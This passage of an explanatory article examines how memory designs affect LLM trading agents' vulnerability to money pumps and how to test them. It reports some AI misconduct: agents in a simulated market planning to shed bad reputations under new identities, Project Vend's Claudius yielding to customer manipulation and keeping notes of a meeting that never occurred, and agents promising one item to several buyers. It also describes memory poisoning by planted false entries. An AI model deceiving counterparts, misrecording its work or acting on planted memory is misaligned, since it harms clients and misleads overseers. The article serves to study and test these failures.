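| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. To check whether stored mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When it had saved everything, or relied on the AI judge, the gap between the corrected and original runs widened as it completed more tasks.

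In trading, the cycle might begin with a swap that cost a dollar for nothing. The agent saves it as "accepted, deal completed". A similar offer comes in, the software retrieves the entry as an example, and the agent accepts again and saves another one. Suppose the software always retrieves the agent's latest decision on a similar bad offer, and the agent accepts 5% of the time after reading a refusal and 90% of the time after reading an acceptance. In the long run, the share of offers it accepts, *s*, must satisfy

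*s* = 0.9*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

so *s* = 1/3. If the agent only ever read refusals, it would accept one bad offer in twenty. Because it also reads its own mistaken acceptances, it accepts one in three. Resetting between episodes would stop this, but a store carries the mistake into every later episode.

If a filter keeps nine out of ten of these mistaken acceptances out of the store, the long-run share falls to about 9%. But a trading agent may not have a good enough filter. The strictest rule in the table compared results with known correct answers, and for most trades nobody knows the correct answer at the time. Profit is a poor substitute, because a bad trade can make money by luck. A pointless loop is easier to catch, since software can check whether the agent has returned to an earlier holding with less money.

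Deleting bad examples also requires a good judge. Removing examples that had led to poor results raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% when deletions relied on correct answers. The same rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% when deletions relied on the AI judge.

Even deleting the right entry may not remove a faulty lesson for good, because the agent can learn it again from actions it took while following it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For example, an agent that has learned "small fees are normal" will pay many small fees. If someone then deletes the lesson, the agent's history will still seem to confirm it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose storing only what happened and how it turned out, and writing new guidance for each task. Their agents succeeded more often with this design than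 with the others they tested, though they note that past mistakes can still influence the agent through the stored histories.

How long an error lasts may depend on what it is about. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced planted errors through repeated conversations with two small models. The longest-lasting errors were about the user's preferences in one model and about plans in the other, and a trading agent relies heavily on both kinds of information.

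### When rewriting ruins a good memory

Lessons can become faulty even when every experience behind them was a success. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the main text 54% is roughly the share it still solved.)

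They also ran a larger version ten times, with 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. Some decline was likely anyway, because they had picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory. But this selection doesn't explain the drop between the first pass and the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of updating memory on the same stream of puzzles. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when the software kept the original solutions. So editing caused much of the drop in accuracy, though the model had already lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

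*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the research, shows how a lesson from a puzzle about recolouring the largest object changed over 50 rounds. The first version mentioned "max size", while the last version used the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute. Similarly, "don't buy camera A back with less than 100 dollars left" could turn into "consider the total cost of a swap", which is sensible advice but wouldn't stop the agent from buying camera A back.

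More capable models had the same problem. When four recent models managed their own memory files, all of them improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. It was the only one of the four that still did better at the end than it had without memory.

Storing memories can still help agents. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% of the time with the full logs of earlier tasks. Methods that turned the logs into lessons scored between 58% and 85%. But the logs keep growing, so developers eventually have to select from them or condense them.

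### Keeping exact facts in a ledger

A lesson such as "this partner usually lowers its price by Friday" is a judgement, and a model has to write it. What the agent holds, has turned down and has promised are facts, and ordinary software can record these exactly. It adds a line for each event, never edits old lines, and corrects mistakes by adding new ones. It also looks entries up by item instead of by similarity. When the partner offers camera A for camera B and 1 dollar, the software checks both cameras and adds the result to the prompt:

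> Holding: camera B and 100 dollars. Best version of camera A turned down: with 100 dollars. Open promises about camera B: none.

As long as the software can identify the items, the partner's wording doesn't affect which entries the model sees, and the software can still block the trade if the model accepts anyway.

When a ledger lasts for months, the software has to add every deposit to the balances in its list of refusals and subtract every withdrawal. Suppose the client deposits another 50 dollars, so the agent now has camera B and 150 dollars. If it buys camera A back for a dollar, it will have camera A and 149 dollars. With the old balances, that would look better than the camera A and 100 dollars it turned down. But the client has lost a dollar, because without the trades they would now have camera A and 150 dollars.

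The client may also change their mind. If they decide in the spring that they need camera A, a refusal from the autumn would still block the purchase, because Thornley's policy assumes that preferences stay the same. The client, but not a trading partner, should be able to cancel a refusal. A promise should stay on the list until the agent has kept it or the other side has released the client from it, even if the entry has gone unread for a long time.

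### False entries and new names

An entry can also be false from the start. Agents save information from messages, web pages and documents, and the people who wrote these may want the agent to remember something untrue. A false entry survives the resets that erase a conversation, so it can affect trades months later. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents and counts memory among the parts that an attacker can target. None of the seven designs with published code enforced loss or position limits outside the model. A developer can reduce the danger by labelling each entry with its source, accepting instructions only from the client, and letting only completed trades change the ledger.

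A partner with a bad record can also return under a new name. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers, and every agent had a lasting memory. Only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. Sellers earned 4 dollars for honestly selling a good product and 6 for passing off a poor one as good, and the only penalty was a bad rating. When questioned about their plans before acting, an average of 63% of sellers showed an intention to escape a bad reputation by re-entering the market under a new identity. Lei and colleagues don't report how many did so.

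In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an 8-dollar deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar and collect the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *c*, a seller who backs a false claim earns 6 − 8*c* dollars on average. An honest sale earns 4 dollars, so cheating is less profitable once *c* is above one quarter. With deposits, sales of misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. The deposits made little difference to cheating when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. Each version was run only five times, and the results varied widely between runs.

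Deposits still protect a buyer when a partner changes its name, because they don't depend on the buyer's memory. A list of refusals also works against renamed partners if the software sorts it by item, since it then blocks the purchase of camera A for a dollar whoever makes the offer. The agent's knowledge of how a partner has behaved is harder to preserve, because a new name gives the partner a clean record. A dishonest partner gains from changing its name whenever it can take more from the agent than the new name costs, so the developer can limit trades with unknown partners to small amounts.

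### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to read, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on information such as balances and expected cash flow.

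Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to get their own prices lowered. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its notes were also unreliable, and at one point included a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

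Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius had better records in the project's second phase. It had a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the shop got a second AI agent as its chief executive. But the new chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Customers could still get Claudius to accept false claims. One person convinced it, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

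We can't tell from this how much the better records helped. Over the same period, Anthropic also switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions, improved the web search and required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these required checks one of the most effective changes. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout, so no clear date separates the two phases.

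The first phase has a similar problem. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because its training had made it too eager to help, an eagerness that better notes would not have changed. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius had saved its plan to end the discount codes, so the plan may have been missing from the notes, or Claudius may have read it and given the next customer a discount anyway.

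## Testing an agent with a sequence of trades

Anthropic changed too many things at once in its shop to isolate the effect of better records. To measure the effect of memory, a tester has to change only the agent's records. No published study appears to have done this with money pumps, though several come close.

Zhao and colleagues' trading experiment compared agents with and without a memory store, and its logs show how memory affected single decisions. In one selected case, Grok 4.20 retrieved two rules it had saved about rises in bitcoin and held back. Three days later, its account was 222 dollars ahead of the account without memory, on balances of about 10,000 dollars. The experiment included no money pumps. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) compares full histories, summaries and retrieved memories on the same tasks, but it measures how many tasks the agents complete, not whether they can be exploited.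 *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Chadwick and colleagues used money pumps to exploit models' intransitive preferences, but does not mention any comparison of memory designs.

The most informative of these studies uses bets instead of trades. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, each in a separate session. They calculated that the guaranteed profit from betting against the model's stated probabilities averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When they put all 14 questions into one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Seeing related decisions together can therefore remove an inconsistency, at least when the model answers them all at once. An agent that reads its old answers one trade at a time may not benefit in the same way.

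### Changing only the record

Suppose the client again owns camera A and 100 dollars, and each run of the test consists of 40 offers, with a break after every tenth offer. The memory designs differ only in what happens to the record at each break.

| Design | What the model reads besides the instructions and the offer | What happens at each break |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Nothing | Nothing |
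| Episodic reset | Offers and replies since the last break | The software deletes them |
| Summary | The latest summary, and offers and replies since | The model combines both into a new summary |
| Memory store | Entries retrieved for this offer, and offers and replies since the last break | The model saves entries, and the software deletes the rest |

The model version, temperature, fixed instructions and starting account are the same for all four memory designs. The test software keeps the account and states the agent's current holding in every offer, using the same wording for each design. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, argues that a trading agent should be able to read this kind of record but not change it. A read-only record also keeps testers from mistaking a misremembered balance for a successful money pump.

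The partner needs a fixed rule, such as "if the agent holds A, offer B for free, and if it holds B, offer A for a dollar". A fixed list of offers won't work, because an agent that refused camera B can't trade it away later. The rule must depend only on what the agent holds and the offer's place in the sequence.

Even so, the runs soon diverge. By the thirtieth offer, one agent may hold A and another B, so a difference between their replies may not come from their records. The tester therefore needs a second test, in which the software stops a run just before an offer, builds all four records from that run's log, and sends each one to the model with the same offer and the same account. If the replies differ by more than noise, the record caused the difference.

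The saved-moment test can't replace the full runs. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied a trading agent whose counterpart asked it to help manipulate a market, while the experimenters altered the model's internal state. When they kept the state altered for a whole episode, the agent refused repeatedly, and its refusals stayed in its context. They also tried each state at a single saved moment with a neutral history. The difference between the two tests was consistent with accumulated history playing a part, but the paper notes that a single moment can't show how much of the difference history explains. The single-moment test also used only one history and one wording of the request, so a tester should save many moments.

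### Choosing the trades

Before running a money pump, the tester should measure the model's preferences with an empty record, because they may contain no cycle to exploit. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 on choices designed to test transitivity in people. The models generally passed, and only versions trained to chat or follow instructions produced violations. Developers are likely to use these versions in agents, so the tester should examine the exact version that will trade.

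If the model's preferences don't form a cycle, the fixed instructions can describe a client whose preferences do. The test then doesn't measure the model's own preferences, but it can still show whether a record helps the agent stop.

| Trades | What the partner offers | When the pump is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | C for A, B for C and A for B, at 1 dollar each | The agent holds A and 97 dollars |
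| Incomplete preferences | B for A at no charge, then A for B and 1 dollar | The agent holds A and 99 dollars |
| Independence | The 20% ticket for the 25% ticket and 50 dollars, then after the draw a sure 3,000 for the ticket and 50 dollars | The agent has paid both fees |
| Harmless | An unused camera of the same model and 5 dollars, for the client's used one | Never, because the client gains |

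The independence pump needs its own starting account, with the 25% ticket and enough money for both fees. The draw eliminates the agent three times out of four, so most runs end before the second fee. To avoid this, the software can let the agent survive every time and count the second fee at a quarter of its value. The prompt must still give the original odds, or the agent would face a different choice.

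The harmless trades identify an agent that refuses every offer, which completes no pumps but is useless to a client who wants to trade. These trades should come from the same partner and use the same wording as the pump offers, or the agent could tell them apart without judging their value. Some should come early in the run and some after the agent has paid a few fees. If the agent accepts the early ones but refuses the later ones, its record may have made it too suspicious.

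### Controls

Each offer should list the agent's item first in half the runs and the partner's item first in the other half. Otherwise, a preference for whichever item is listed first could be mistaken for a preference between cameras.

The tester measures noise by sending the same prompt many times. In the experiment by Andrews and Sarkar, 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions, so noise explained little of the inconsistency. A model can give steady answers to most questions and still fail a stricter test, which checks whether its repeated answers fit a stable mix of rankings. When PrefGraph ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, the pass rate in most scenarios was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than in its test of single answers. Chance may explain some of that drop, because 20 answers per question give only a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer.

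Another control hides the agent's past replies. The software replaces each one with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did, but still shows the offers and holdings, so the agent can work out which trades it accepted. If the agent now stops repeating a bad trade, it was probably repeating it because it could see its earlier replies.

The tester also needs a false history of the same length as the real one, because any extra text can change a model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar added one irrelevant sentence, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," to their prompts. Most of the seven sentences they tested made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the sure profit about tenfold.

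One useful false history describes trades in unrelated goods with another partner, which shows the effect of length alone. Another keeps the real offers but reverses the agent's replies and adjusts the holdings to match. Liu and colleagues replaced histories in a similar way to show that the content of a history reduced cooperation more than its length did.

For the summary design, the tester should compare each summary with the full log. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) argues that what a memory must keep depends on what affects decisions, not on how faithfully it describes the past. By this standard, a summary can leave out a hundred trades if none of them matters to a later offer. The tester can give the model the same offers twice, once with the summary and once with the log. If the model refuses to buy back camera A when it has the log but agrees when it has the summary,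 searching the summary for the earlier refusal will usually show whether the summarizer dropped it or the model overlooked it.

### Measuring the losses

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Extraction per offer | The money the agent lost to pump offers, divided by the number of pump offers |
| Completed pumps | The share of runs in which the agent makes every trade in a pump |
| Reversals | The share of pairs of opposite swaps in which the agent pays for both |
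| Adherence to a plan | The share of choices that match the plan the agent stated before the first offer |
| Gains forgone | The value of the good trades it refused, divided by the value of all the good trades it was offered |

The number of completed pumps leaves out partial losses. If an agent pays for two swaps of the cyclic pump and refuses the third, the pump isn't complete, but extraction per offer includes the 2 dollars the agent lost. If the client has a value for each camera, the tester should also add the difference in value between the camera the agent started with and the one it ends up with.

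Some reversals are random. If an agent accepts an offer 70% of the time, two identical calls give different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. The tester therefore has to compare the observed reversal rate with the rate expected by chance.

Measuring adherence has a similar problem, because an agent with a fresh context may act as it planned without seeing the plan. If its choices match its stated plan 60% of the time, and the choices of an agent with the full history match 85% of the time, only the extra 25 percentage points can be due to the history.

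The measures can also rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent loses 10 dollars to pumps and takes all ten good trades, each worth 5 dollars, while another loses nothing to pumps but refuses all the good trades. The first agent's client gains 40 dollars overall and the second's gains nothing, even though the second agent has a perfect score on pumps.

Losses also depend on the size of the trades. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as simply present or absent, because anyone can double the loss by doubling every stake. For their measure, Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to one unit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) instead gives the largest share of its starting wealth that a forecaster can be certain to lose through bets that each look fair when offered. If *D* is the distance between its present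 forecast and the forecast it should expect to hold after learning more, the share is

*D* / (1 + *D*)

For example, if a model gives a 50% chance of rain now but its later forecasts will average 75%, it has *D* = 0.25 and can lose 20% of its wealth. For trades, the simplest solution is to use the same fees in every design and report the loss in dollars and as a share of the starting account.

### The money pump index

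Economists measure exploitability from ordinary purchases. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index, the share of a buyer's spending that a trader could have extracted.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example that makes the calculation easy to follow. Call the two goods apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2, and the buyer gets one apple and two pears for 5 dollars. On Tuesday the prices are the other way around, and the buyer gets two apples and one pear, again for 5 dollars. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 4 dollars. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each day and exchanged it for the one the buyer wanted, charging the difference in price, would make 1 dollar a day. The index is the trader's profit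 divided by the buyer's spending, or 2/10 = 20%. In general, for a cycle of purchases,

MPI = ∑ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / ∑ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ

where *x*ₖ is the basket bought at prices *p*ₖ, and the last basket is followed by the first.

Echenique and colleagues applied this index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices, but the average index was only about 6% of food spending, or roughly $13 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could explain an index of that size.

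The index ignores the order of an agent's purchases and how long a loop lasts, which are what matter most for an agent with memory. It depends only on which baskets the agent bought at which prices. If an agent repeats the Monday and Tuesday purchases a hundred times, each inconsistent pair still has an index of 20%, the same as for an agent that noticed the problem after one round and stopped. Echenique and colleagues call their trader a "fictional character", so the index doesn't test whether the buyer would refuse the next deal.

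The index also can't distinguish an irrational agent from one that has changed its mind. Echenique and colleagues show that a buyer who switches between two sets of stable preferences can have a positive index. An agent that learns on Tuesday that the client is allergic to apples might have a high index even though it changed its purchases for a good reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a broader problem. The theory assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, while tests of language models treat the prompt as something like a budget. When the record changes between purchases, it's not obvious that the choices come from a single decision rule. A tester can avoid this last problem by calculating the index from choices that all use the same record.

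The calculation becomes difficult with long logs. The grocery data cover 26 four-week periods, which could form about 4 × 10²⁵ different cycles. In a comment on the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average over all cycles is computationally hard to find. Kader (2026) estimates this average by sampling in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*. His results on the grocery data are close to those from cycles of at most four purchases, so checking short cycles may be enough.

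### How many runs to make

Suppose agents with one design complete a pump in 25% of runs and agents with another in 15%. The number of runs needed per design to detect this difference is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247

or 250 with a slightly more careful formula. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. A smaller difference needs far more runs. To tell 25% from 20%, the tester needs about 1,090 per design.

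Comparing every pair of four designs takes six tests, and running each at the 5% level produces false positives too often. If the tester divides the 5% equally among the six tests, each design needs about 380 runs. *FlexA-Mem* uses the Holm method, which is less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The study also fixed its code and five predictions before the final test on unused tasks. One apparent lead over a rival memory system was no longer significant after the Holm correction, without which the paper might have reported it as a finding.

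It would be a mistake to count every offer as a separate observation. Offers within a run share a record, so an early acceptance can influence all the later replies. If *m* is the number of offers per run and *ρ* the correlation between replies in the same run, the offers contain about as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 40 offers and a correlation of 0.3, this is only about three. A tester with 25 runs has 1,000 replies, but they're worth about 79 independent ones.

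The correlation between replies is also likely to differ between memory designs. With a fresh context, replies to the same prompt are independent, while with a full history each reply depends on earlier ones. Treating each offer as a separate data point would therefore overstate the certainty of the results mostly for agents with memory. It's safer to calculate one result per run and compare those. Andrews and Sarkar similarly treated all their forecasts for one date as a group when they calculated the margin of error.

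For an agent with a memory store, a run has to include every episode that uses the same store. If the tester runs 250 episodes with one store, an error saved in the first can affect the other 249, so the test has produced only one run. Each new run should start with a fresh copy of the same initial store.

### Reading the results

The figures in this table are invented. Three agents each face one cyclic pump per run for 250 runs, with a different set of three goods in every run. The partner makes each offer once. In the summary design, compaction happens just before the last swap, and the summary leaves out the agent's earlier acceptances.

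| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps completed, fresh context | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Pumps completed, episodic reset | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Pumps completed, summary | 22% | 22% | 6% |
| Pumps completed, memory store | 22% | 22% | 83% |
| Identical calls that disagree, empty record | 0% | 48% | 38% |
| Pumps completed again when the reset test is repeated | 100% | 22% | 22% |

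A tester who used only the episodic reset would conclude that the three agents are equally exploitable. Agent 1 has circular preferences over 22% of the sets of goods, and it fails on the same sets every time, whatever it remembers.

Agent 2 loses because its choices are noisy. It accepts each swap 60% of the time, so it completes the three-swap loop with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. In a second test, it completes the loop on mostly different goods.

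Agent 3 shows a history effect. It accepts a swap 25% of the time when its record is empty and 94% of the time when it can see that it accepted an earlier one. If each swap takes place in a fresh context, the agent completes the loop with probability 0.25³, or about 2%. With the history in view, the probability rises to 0.25 × 0.94², or 22%. With the summary, it is 0.25 × 0.94 × 0.25, or 6%, because the earlier acceptances are hidden by the time the agent reaches the last swap. The memory store retrieves an acceptance from an earlier episode before the loop begins, so the agent has a 94% chance of accepting each of the three swaps.

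Agent 3 also gives different answers to identical calls, so its losses begin with random variation and grow because of its memory. The controls would show what in the record raises acceptance. If hiding the agent's old replies brought acceptance back to 25%, the agent had been copying them. If an unrelated history of equal length also raised acceptance to 94%, the content of the record wouldn't matter, and the tester would have to examine prompt length.

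Real agents will probably combine all three patterns, and the differences will be less clear. With 250 runs, a measured rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

### Simulated markets as test settings

A scripted partner shows how much a determined opponent could extract, but not how often an agent loses money in ordinary trading. Simulated markets can help measure that. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran second-hand markets with 100 agents each for 30 simulated days, saved each market's state, and ran copies from that point for another week. In each copy, the model being tested took over the same 20 agents, with the same goods and histories. A tester could start from the saved states and vary the memory design instead of the model.

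The simulator also checks agents' actions against its records of who owns what. All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions, and they did so more often under deadline pressure. Each negotiation can look reasonable on its own, so a test that examines one deal at a time would miss the problem. *BazaarBench* reports that two earlier settings, A2A-NT and Magentic Marketplace, cover only a single trial or transaction, which is too short for a money pump.

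*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests agents on contracts that pay out if an event happens. Its standard agent has something close to a fresh context, because at each step it receives only the current state, such as its cash, positions and prices. The benchmark logs every message for exact replay, so a tester could add the other three memory designs and run them on the same market data. But those prices don't respond to an agent's weaknesses, so the tester would also have to add a trading partner that does.

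In a market of language-model agents, the other traders respond to what an agent does, which makes the results harder to compare. One unusual sale can change the offers everyone receives afterwards, so the 20 agents in one *BazaarBench* market aren't 20 independent runs. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran only one continuation for each combination of market, model and instructions. To compare memory designs, a tester would have to repeat each continuation many times and treat each whole market as one observation.
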